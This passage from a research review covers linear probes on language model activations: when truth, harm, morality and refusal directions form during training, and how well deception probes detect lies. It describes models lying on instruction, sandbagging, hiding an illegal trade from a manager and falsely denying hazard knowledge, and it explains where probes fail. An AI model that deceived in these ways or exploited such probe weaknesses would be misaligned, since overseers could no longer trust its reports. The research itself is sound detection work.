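| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

A probe on an untrained network should score about 0.5 on this task, so its score of 0.383 suggests the AUCs could be off by as much as 0.1. Late in training, the AUC also dropped from 0.835 to 0.783 within 10,000 steps and then recovered. The overall rise is too large to be noise, but the small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise.

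Some of this fits the toy model. Truth was not readable at step 1,000, when the language model knew almost none of the facts. Its sensitivity to false context kept growing after its knowledge had nearly levelled off. From step 80,000 to the end of training, the extra uncertainty rose by 24%, while the share of correct completions rose by only 6%. Ravfogel and colleagues see this late growth as a slower version of the second phase.

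But correct completions and the probe's AUC rose almost together, with no long stretch in which the model had learned the facts and a probe could not read truth. At step 3,000, correct completions had reached 28% of their final level, and the AUC had made 26% of its eventual rise above 0.5. At step 20,000, the figures were 75% and 77%. In the toy model, truth became readable more than seven times later than the facts were learned. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a real model encounters new facts throughout training. If truth became readable a little later for each fact, the average over many facts would look gradual. The probe results do not track individual facts, so this explanation remains a guess.

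The mechanism does not seem to carry over to Pythia either. The truth signal built up gradually over many layers, and there was no sign that normalisation made it linearly readable. The checkpoints are therefore consistent with the theory's claim that a model needs to know facts before it can represent truth, but they do not support its account of how the truth direction arises.

A test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave more support to the hypothesis that models use the truth of earlier statements. When completing a sentence about which language a person speaks, the model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences of the same kind as after two false ones. Shifting the model's activations along the direction from the mean for false sentences to the mean for true ones tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.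 The model therefore seems to use this direction as well as represent it, at least in this setting.

### How long truth keeps becoming more readable

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports newer measurements, which concern the statement itself instead of its context. Wu and Wei created up to a million labelled statements about 37 kinds of fact. Each false statement differs from a true one only in its answer, and the wrong answer is true of someone else, so a probe cannot succeed by learning which answers are usually false. Probes on the first layer scored close to chance, which suggests that wording alone reveals little about whether a statement is true.

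In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the AUC rose from 0.714 at step 10,000 to 0.849 at the end of the main stage of pretraining, and to 0.889 in the finished base model. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.823 to 0.897 and then 0.928. Truth was fairly readable early on in both models and became more readable throughout pretraining, with no obvious step at which it first became readable.

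Probe results also depend on the number of labels. In another model family, Qwen2.5, a simple probe needed about 1,800 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance on the smallest model, but only about 15 on the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. A researcher with a hundred labelled statements could therefore conclude that a small model does not represent truth, when more labels would show that it does.

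Post-training improved the probes further, mostly when labels were scarce. For the smaller OLMo model, the AUC rose from 0.79 to between 0.84 and 0.86 with 1,000 labels, but only from 0.889 to 0.904 with a million. Wu and Wei found that, with a million labels, the whole gain was present after the model had trained on example conversations, before any training on human preferences. One explanation is that post-training adds little information about truth but makes it more prominent, so a probe needs fewer examples to find it.

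### What "truth" means in these experiments

In the four-token language, the correct attribute of a subject is only the one that appears with it most often. If most of the training texts paired Australia with Sydney, the model would learn a direction that marks "Australia Sydney" as true. Ravfogel and colleagues also take truth in real models to mean agreement with the majority of the training data. Probes trained on human-checked labels can still do well, because for most simple facts the usual claim is also correct.

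Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models prefer correct answers when correct and incorrect ones are equally frequent in the training data. Each mathematical problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give 50% of the probability to the correct solution and 50% to all the possible errors combined. The model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in either case.

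Consistency does not fully explain the results, since the same model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time when a different false rule produced the errors. The results also measure what the models predict, so they do not show what a probe would find. But they point to a limit of the theory. In the four-token language, false attributes are random, which lets the model distinguish false texts from true ones. If each subject instead had one wrong attribute that all false texts used, a model could learn both the true system and the false one. A direction might then separate the two systems, but only their frequencies would indicate which one was true.

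A model can also represent how plausible a claim sounds. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 checkpoints examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Accuracy repeatedly jumped up and down between checkpoints during pretraining, while results on ordinary tests stayed stable.

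Wen and colleagues suggest that the model contains one pattern for what is true and another for what sounds true, and that training keeps changing which one dominates. They did not examine activations in this test. Still, a probe trained on obvious claims has the same problem as the model, since both patterns fit its labels equally well. Its accuracy could rise when the model learns what sounds plausible, and a curve of probe accuracy would then misdate when truth becomes readable. Surprising truths and popular misconceptions would make a better test set for checkpoints, though no probe can do well on it until the model knows these rarer facts.

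### How far truth directions transfer

Ying and colleagues found that their truth probes transferred well to some domains but not to sycophantic lying. To explain this, they trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first direction they removed classified every domain with an accuracy of at least 0.85. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked well on one domain and were near chance on the rest. A probe trained on a single domain can learn any mixture of shared and domain-specific directions, and you can't tell which mixture it learned from its accuracy on that domain.

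Negation has caused problems for truth probes since the earliest work, partly because of the choice of layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. From layer 4 to layer 10, these probes were nearly perfect on such statements but ranked negated ones in almost exactly the wrong order, with an AUC close to 0. Probes trained in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

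This is consistent with early layers representing only whether the city and the country match, and later layers combining this with the word "not". At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and one that stays the same explained about 10%. By layer 12, each explained about 33%. These measurements come from a finished model, so they show what changes across layers, not over training. Researchers could test probes on negated statements at each checkpoint to find out whether the match also becomes readable earlier in training.

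*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that how well a probe transfers to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to general question-answering.

How well a truth probe transfers to other statements seems to depend more on the amount of computation they require than on their topic. Without any instruction in the prompt, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, reached an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about cities at layer 25. The same probe did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still on those with three. Longer lists had a similar effect on counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two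 cities are in a country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model still represented whether those statements were true, but in a different direction.

Rewording a statement can make its truth harder for a linear probe to read, as well as change the direction that represents it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, changing the word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a change in direction alone could not explain a failure. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, probes on simple original statements had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, measured by the probability the model assigned them. All four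 model families tested showed this decline, and larger Llama models were no more robust than smaller ones.

The score also fell for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so knowing a fact in one wording is evidently not enough to make its truth readable in another. This may be because, as in the toy model, the comparison works only if the statement triggers the stored fact, and an unfamiliar wording may not trigger it. Haller and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that scores held up better in some subjects, such as marketing and sociology, than in others, such as history. The amount of pretraining text on a subject did not explain the difference, even though linear maps for individual factual relations depend strongly on how often the facts appear.

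## When do harm and refusal become readable?

A probe that flags dangerous requests could be detecting that a request is harmful, that an act is morally wrong, or that the model is about to refuse. These usually occur together, but a model may answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and a story about a betrayed friend describes a wrong act but contains no request.

Researchers try to separate the three by choosing which texts to compare and which token to read.

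| Concept | Texts compared | Where researchers usually read the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harmful and harmless requests | Last token of the request |
| Morality | Moral and neutral texts, or right and wrong acts | Average over the text |
| Refusal | Requests the model refuses and requests it answers | Last token before the reply |

### What the theories predict

The learning times of linear networks suggest that a direction for harmful subject matter forms early in pretraining, and that directions for finer distinctions between requests form later. A direction for wrongness should also form in pretraining, because whether an act was cruel affects what people say about it next.

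Refusal should form when training first rewards it, usually in post-training but possibly earlier if the pretraining text contains refusals.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, explains why training on refusals might produce a single direction. In the notation of the output formula, λ(x) is the final activation on a request x and γ(y) is the stored vector of a word y. If the refusal begins with the word r, the loss on that word is −log P(r | x), and its gradient with respect to λ(x) is

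Σ_y P(y | x) γ(y) − γ(r).

To lower the loss, training moves the activation towards γ(r) and away from the average vector of the words the model currently expects. If every refusal begins with "I", training moves the activation for every harmful request towards the same vector.

Refusals that begin with different words should push activations in more directions. To test this, Labunets fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words across the refusals from 1 to 16. The refusal activations spread over more directions as the number of first words increased.

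### Morality in pretraining checkpoints

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, taken every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. The table shows when each probe's accuracy, averaged over all layers, first reached 70%. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only which words occur.

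| What the probe distinguishes | Step | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral verbs ("betrayed", "greeted") | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| Right and wrong acts in context | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 6,000 | 0.59 |

The concepts became readable in exactly the order of how easily they can be identified from words alone. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, we therefore can't tell from this timing whether the model was learning about morality or about words.

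The contextual test was designed to be harder for a word-based classifier. Within each pair, the act stays the same and the context determines whether it is wrong. For example, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. The four kinds of pair varied the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no distinguishing words with them. The probe's accuracy was 0.55 on the untrained model, 0.67 at training step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, and it levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000. The word-based classifier reached only 0.60 on the same transfer test.

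So something more general than individual words became readable early in pretraining, but it may have been unpleasantness rather than wrongness. A model's activations could encode that "humiliate" and "guilty" are both unpleasant, which word counts don't capture, without representing whether the act is wrong. Some pairs count against this explanation because the better act is described with the less pleasant word. For example, giving bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one, although "hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy". Testing a sentiment probe on the same pairs would help to settle the question.

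*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) is the most detailed study of both morality and refusal. It compares the open-weight models OLMo-3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS. It concludes that moral representations form during pretraining, while post-training largely builds the refusal decision. Its checkpoint evidence comes only from the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3.

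For morality, the study used three datasets of short stories, fables and everyday judgments. For each dataset, it took the difference between the mean activations for moral and neutral texts as a direction, and the three directions span a *moral subspace*. At step 1,000, the cosine between the moral direction and its fully trained form was already 0.869. It reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining, but any direction's cosine must approach 1 as training nears the checkpoint used for comparison.

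A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at all 25 checkpoints tested, from pretraining through post-training. The concept was therefore readable by the earliest checkpoint, but this result can't show when it first became readable. It also doesn't show that the model represents wrongness, because the dataset labels returning extra change to a cashier as moral and counting the change as neutral. The directions the probe finds therefore mark whether a text raises a moral matter. The contextual test on OLMo-2 is better evidence about right and wrong.

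The first stage of post-training, which uses example conversations, rotated the moral directions about 40° from those in the base model (cosine 0.757). Preference training and reinforcement learning then left them almost unchanged. New probes trained after the rotation still worked perfectly.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the claim about pretraining with evidence from more models. It reports that all seven base models tested separated every moral category, such as care or fairness, and that post-training altered this structure but did not introduce it. However, the threshold for separation was an AUC of only 0.55, barely above chance.

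### Harm or topic words?

Similar evidence suggests that models represent harmful requests before post-training. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) found that simple classifiers could tell harmful inputs from normal ones with close to 100% accuracy, starting in the early layers. The classifiers did about as well in models without alignment training as in models with it.

Classifiers on the input word vectors did little better than chance, but this may not rule out wording as an explanation. If the classifiers used only the last token's vector, as is common in this kind of work, they had no information about the earlier words. The next few layers could have copied information about topic words to that token.

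Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained harm probes on the last layer of several finished assistants. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but word-counting classifiers mostly exceeded 95% too. The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the requests as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of harmful datasets.

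Wang and colleagues also found that a Llama 3.1 probe trained on one harmful dataset recognised only 29% of the requests in another. This result is harder to interpret because a probe with a fixed cut-off can miss most harmful requests if a new dataset shifts every score downwards, even if its direction still ranks them above harmless ones. AUC would have shown whether the direction failed or only the cut-off did. The experiment with rewritten requests is better evidence that the probes relied on phrasing.

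Plotting such a probe's accuracy across checkpoints could therefore show when the model learned to distinguish phrasing rather than harm. Models may still have a direction for harm, since a probe will use whatever separates its training examples most easily. Tsatsos's harm probes, for example, did better than a classifier given only the wording, though sometimes only slightly.

Pairs of similar requests are a partial solution. The harm direction in Reblitz-Richardson's four-model study comes from pairs such as a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and a request for help managing them honestly. This keeps the form of the request roughly constant, but a word like "embezzle" still identifies the harmful one. The strongest test would use requests in which the same words are harmful in one context and harmless in another, as the moral test on OLMo-2 is meant to do.

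### Refusal in post-training

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal develops from something already in the base model by giving OLMo-3 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests before and after post-training. At the last token before the reply, the cosine between the base model's direction and the finished model's refusal direction was 0.155. For random directions with a similar pattern of variance, the cosine was below 0.070 in 95% of cases, so the base model has a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

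Directions computed from different halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise can't explain the low cosine. The precursor also didn't gradually turn into the refusal direction. Across 13 late-pretraining checkpoints, its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, while its cosine with its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0.

The paper contrasts 0.155 for refusal with 0.999 for morality, but the morality figure comes from comparing checkpoints within pretraining. The comparable figure for morality across post-training is 0.757. This is still far higher than 0.155, so the conclusion holds, but the contrast is smaller than the paper suggests.

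The choice of token also makes the comparison uneven. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the moral directions over ordinary text, but took the refusal direction from an assistant-turn token, which a base model may rarely have seen. Some of the change could therefore come from the model learning to use that token as well as learning to refuse.

The finished refusal direction ranked in the lowest tenth by variance, while the precursor was near the 37th percentile. This need not contradict the neural feature ansatz, which concerns averages over the training data, because refusal may matter for only a small share of that data. The refusal direction's variance also depends on the sample, and will be low if few of the texts are requests that the model would refuse.

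Labunets found a similar timeline in the smaller OLMo-2. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and intervening on its candidate refusal direction barely affected refusals. After training on example conversations, the model refused nearly all of the prompts, and intervening on the direction changed its behaviour. From that stage on, the direction stayed closely aligned with its final form, although its effect on behaviour was larger after the later stages.

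The negative result for the base model is weaker evidence than it looks. The test measures changes in the refusal rate, so a model that rarely refuses will score low regardless of what it represents internally. The released checkpoints also differ in their data, training objectives and amount of training, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences produced the direction.

Labunets also checked whether training on refusals moves activations along the refusal direction, as the gradient formula suggests. In the finished model, a small training step on the first word of refusals changed the activations mainly along one axis. At the seventh layer, this axis had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in a space of that size. This fits the proposed origin of the direction, but a calculation on a finished model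 can't show how the direction formed.

Later stages of post-training may reorganise something other than refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the weights that models need to write harmful replies. They set small groups of weights to zero and measured how much harmful content and general ability each dropped. If harmful content can drop a lot while general ability drops only a little, the weights behind the two are largely separate.

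They applied this test to OLMo-3 after each training stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. After pretraining and after training on example conversations, most of the apparent separation came from refusal. A separation that refusal could not explain appeared only with preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies. Additional training of any kind might have contributed, but a Mistral model that had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training showed no such separation, which suggests instruction training alone is not enough.

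These experiments are about weights, so they don't show when a linear direction formed. After Orgad and colleagues impaired a model's ability to write harmful replies, the model could still largely recognise and explain harm. A probe that detects this recognition may therefore be weak evidence of what the model can write or is about to write.

### Harm and refusal across layers

In a fully trained model, whether a probe can tell harm from refusal depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed a harm direction and a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The harm direction was computed at the end of the request and the refusal direction just before the reply. The cosine similarity between the two directions was highest around layer 12 and fell in the late layers, and by layer 27 they were nearly perpendicular.

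The harm and refusal directions might differ only because they were computed from different tokens. To check this, Chua and colleagues also computed both directions from the first 32 tokens of the replies. For refusal, they compared refusals with harmful answers, so that the direction would not depend on the prompt. At layer 27, the harm direction from the prompt aligned with the one from the reply, and so did the two refusal directions. Harm and refusal remained nearly perpendicular. The researchers found the same structure in five model families.

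However, their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, which can differ in style as well as harmfulness. The prompt-based harm direction may therefore partly reflect style, a problem Wang and colleagues also found in harm probes.

In checkpoint studies, a probe at layer 12 could therefore mix the two concepts. Its score might rise in pretraining because the model learns about harm, and again in post-training because the model learns to refuse. A probe in a late layer would be less likely to mix them. This is an inference, since these measurements compare layers of finished models, not stages of training.

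Refusal also seems to be distinct from moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with one that separates approving from disapproving judgments, reading both at the last token before the reply. The cosines were 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen2.5 and 0.08 in Llama 3.1. Activations at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 independent directions, so random directions can reach cosines of 0.4 or more. The measured cosines are therefore no evidence of a link, but they can't rule out a weak one.

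Reblitz-Richardson tested the link more directly in OLMo-3 by taking 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite judgments and replacing part of the activation for one request with the corresponding part for the other. Replacing only the part along 16 moral directions reproduced 24% of the full replacement's effect along the refusal direction and 66% of its effect on moral judgment. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends more on harm than on morality in general, but with so few pairs, the confidence interval for the main comparison between refusal and judgment included zero.

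Not all the other models followed this pattern. In Llama 3.1, moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so its refusal seems to draw on moral content broadly. The result for Qwen2.5 was inconclusive, and the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. Findings about what refusal depends on in OLMo-3 may therefore not hold for other model families.

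### Refusals in the pretraining text

A base model's pretraining data may already include refusals and assistant dialogue. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused an average of 3% of harmless requests. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, adding the chat version's refusal direction made the base model refuse more often. The researchers concluded that post-training had strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models.

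ChatGPT's replies could have entered the training text of both models. Commenters also noted that developers filter this text and may add synthetic instructions to it. As a partial control, the researchers included the first LLaMA model, whose web data dates from before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so ChatGPT's replies can't be the only source of refusals. But its refusals were short and blunt, and steering it with its own refusal direction often produced replies claiming not to understand the request. Its refusal direction also differed more from that of its chat version, which suggests that post-training added something new.

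The refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of the requests with a plain prompt and all of them when the prompt described a helpful assistant. Many of those replies were claims of incompetence. A count of phrases such as "I cannot" therefore overstates how often a base model refuses because a request is harmful.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse transfer, from base models to their chat versions, and found that it generally worked poorly. Its models included Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the two in which the chat direction had worked on the base model. Both results could be true if post-training builds a new direction that partly uses mechanisms already in the base model. The cosine of 0.155 in OLMo-3 also fits a weak starting point followed by a large change.

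None of this contradicts the theory, which predicts that refusal forms when training rewards it, whether or not developers call that stage pretraining. The theory can't predict when this will happen until someone measures how often refusals occur in the training text and how much they help prediction. Reblitz-Richardson and Labunets both measured the base model for comparison, but neither varied the pretraining text.

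*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that were given different text in the last part of pretraining and then the same post-training. After training on example conversations, none of the others differed significantly in refusal rate from the version that had seen safety text. They diverged during preference training, when the safety version refused harmful requests most consistently. Pretraining had therefore left a difference that did not show in refusal rates until later. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models with similarly safe behaviour can differ in how readable hazardous concepts are, depending on their earlier training.

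The experiment with six versions measured behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the refusal direction formed earlier in some of them. Researchers could find out by pretraining two models on the same text, with and without assistant dialogue, and comparing the refusal direction at each checkpoint.

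## What do the theories and the evidence say about deception?

To deceive, a speaker must state something, believe the opposite, and aim to mislead the listener.

| | Aims to mislead | Does not aim to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelieves the statement | Deception | Fiction, role-play, sarcasm |
| Believes the statement | Misleading choice of truths | Honest statement, even if mistaken |

Researchers differ on what counts as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, so a carefully chosen true statement can qualify. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, counts any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, regardless of the model's aim. A probe can therefore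 succeed under one definition and fail under another.

### Recognising a lie and telling one

Suppose a model reads a story in which a burglar claims to be a plumber. Tracking what the burglar knows, says and wants helps the model predict the rest of the story. Now suppose the model itself lies, by telling a user that it doesn't know an answer it does know. The direction in its activations that marks the burglar's lie may or may not mark the model's own.

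Other people's lies and the model's own also have different training histories. Pretraining text is full of other people's lies, but the model has no settled role of its own until post-training makes it an assistant. When the assistant deceives, it might reuse what the model learned about lying characters, or it might have learned a narrow habit that involves no representation of deceit.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with an opossum and a poker player. The opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened, while the poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

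A direction found using texts about lying is weak evidence about a model's own lies. Lee and colleagues list deception among the features that researchers have found as directions in the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, but finding such a feature doesn't establish whether it marks lying described in text or lying by the model itself.

### What each theory predicts

In linear networks, the time needed to learn a distinction is proportional to 1/(fm), where f is how common the distinction is and m is how much it changes the prediction. For a lie in a text, m is large only if the lie affects what comes later, as when someone confesses or a detective finds out. Suppose one passage in 10,000 contains such a lie, one in 100 contains violence, and both change the prediction equally. The model then needs about a hundred times as much text to learn to represent the lie as to learn to represent violence.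 So a direction for other people's lies should form late in pretraining, and a direction for the model's own lies should form only once some stage of training rewards or punishes them.

Researchers could test this by pretraining two models on the same text, after removing the passages that expose a lie from one copy. If deceit became readable equally early in both models, its usefulness for prediction would not determine the timing.

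Deception is also a composite concept. Let b be 1 if the speaker believes a claim and −1 if not, let s be 1 if the speaker asserts the claim and −1 if the speaker denies it, and let a be 1 if the speaker aims to mislead and −1 otherwise. The following expression is 1 for deception and 0 for everything else:

D = ¼(1 + a)(1 − bs) = ¼(1 + a − bs − abs).

If all eight combinations are equally common, only the aim correlates with D by itself, because b and s always appear as a product. A network trained to predict D would therefore pick up signs of the aim first and then have to find b and s together, which gives a leap complexity of 2. If predicting text has already produced directions for belief and assertion, the network only has to combine them.

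The formula also implies that a probe can score well without detecting deception itself. Every deceptive case has a = 1, but so do a third of the other cases. A probe that detects only the aim would therefore reach an AUC of 2/3 + ½ · 1/3 ≈ 0.83.

This account predicts that belief and assertion become readable before deception does. It would be evidence against the account if, at some checkpoint, probes could detect deception on texts balanced for wording and aim but could not detect what the speaker believes.

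The gradient outer product adds the condition that a layer should amplify a deception direction only if the output depends on it. The output of the model that lies to Alice may depend just on her name rather than on a deception direction. Smith and colleagues similarly point out that a chess program can play many discovered attacks (moves that unblock another piece's line of attack) without an internal feature for them, because it finds each one through the same general search. The neural feature ansatz would be wrong about deception if researchers found weights that strongly amplified a deception direction along which the output hardly changed, even in cases where deception matters. Decoding the direction from the residual stream would not be enough to show this.

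Role-play, sales talk and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) may not share a direction. If they do, their abstraction score α is high, and a probe trained on one should usually work on the others. If a linear probe trained on plenty of examples from all the contexts together still could not classify them all, that would rule out a single shared direction. It would count against Yang and colleagues' error formula if probes transferred well between contexts with an α near zero, or failed to transfer despite a high α and well-separated classes.

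### Probes trained on instructed lies

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the method.

1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, or a deceptive one.
2. In both cases, insert the same factual statement as the model's reply, such as one about the size of blue whales.
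3. Record the activations for the reply's tokens, leaving out the last five so that the probe cannot see whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Train a logistic regression to tell which instruction the model had received.

The probe then scored above 0.96 AUC on quite different situations. In one, the model plays a trading agent that acts on an illegal tip and may hide this from its manager, and in another it deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags".

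Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets. They also trained probes with instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The table shows five of the datasets. Those named MASK come from a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

| Dataset | AUC, original instructions | AUC, best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (false claims about itself) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
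| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the right-hand column are optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they chose one probe in advance for all ten datasets, the average was 0.721. Yet probes trained on a dataset's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Almost every dataset therefore had a readable difference between lies and honest replies, but that difference varied from one dataset to another.

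Across 2,000 deception probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive. The original probe also flagged harmless fiction. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, the probe classified the answer as deceptive. A probe that responded to the role, or to a motive for lying, would make these mistakes.

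Ying and colleagues found a related failure when they told a model to pretend to be dishonest and counted its *true* statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. It's debatable whether these true statements are lies, since they match the model's beliefs.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared linear probes with more flexible quadratic ones on Mistral Small and found no consistent gain from the added flexibility. The paper also tested probes trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and together. No single type of lie was the best to train on for every test, and training on all three together was not best on any test.

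### When a lie and an honest reply use the same words

Probes do worse than chance on one dataset in Liars' Bench. The model has to say whether it knows the answer to a question about a biological or cyber hazard, and the reply is a lie if the model denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B, and most of Moustafa and colleagues' probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on Mistral Small. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents such a false denial in the opposite direction to a direct fabrication.

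Wording offers a simpler explanation. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies do. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge separates the lies from the honest replies with an AUC of 0.916. A probe that gives low scores to "I don't know" will therefore seem to have the concept of lying reversed.

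Good scores on this dataset are no more trustworthy. A probe built in nearly the same way scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, but some random directions there reached 0.926. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore isolated the replies that consist only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times as an honest denial. They tested two kinds of direction, neither of which requires labelled lies.

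The *persona direction* is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The *knowledge direction* comes from comparing 60 questions that the model can answer with 60 that nobody can, each followed by the same denial. The table gives the AUC on identical replies and the 97.5th percentile for random directions.

| Model | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
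|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B (34 lies) | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

When the words are the same, the persona direction does about as well as a random direction that performs well by chance. The knowledge direction does better on Llama and Mistral and slightly better on Qwen. The Gemma sample is too small to draw a conclusion.

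This makes sense if deception combines what the model knows, b, with what it asserts, s. When every reply makes the same assertion, s is fixed, so the product bs depends only on b, and a direction for b is enough to find the lies. It wouldn't be enough in general, because the model can have the same knowledge when it answers honestly. The result is evidence that one ingredient of deception is readable, but not that deception itself has a direction. The lies and the honest denials also answer different questions, so the probe may partly be detecting the question rather than what the model knows.

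### How much do different lies share?

The persona direction did much better over whole datasets. Al Zami and colleagues trained ordinary probes on one Llama dataset at a time. These probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance. The persona direction averaged 0.916 on the same transfer measure. It also beat the ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it averaged only 0.453. A second set of prompts got Qwen to play its roles far more faithfully, but the average rose only to 0.469.

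Playing a liar and lying seem to have something in common in three of the four models, but it may not be deceit. A direction that contrasts sycophantic characters with blunt ones, none of them deceptive, averaged 0.936 on Llama without the hazard dataset, slightly more than the persona direction's 0.917.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* measured the angle between the directions for lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction and lies it told spontaneously, because the scenario gave it a reason to. The cosine was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, where chance is about 0.01. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98% accurate on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies were at most 89% accurate on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies.

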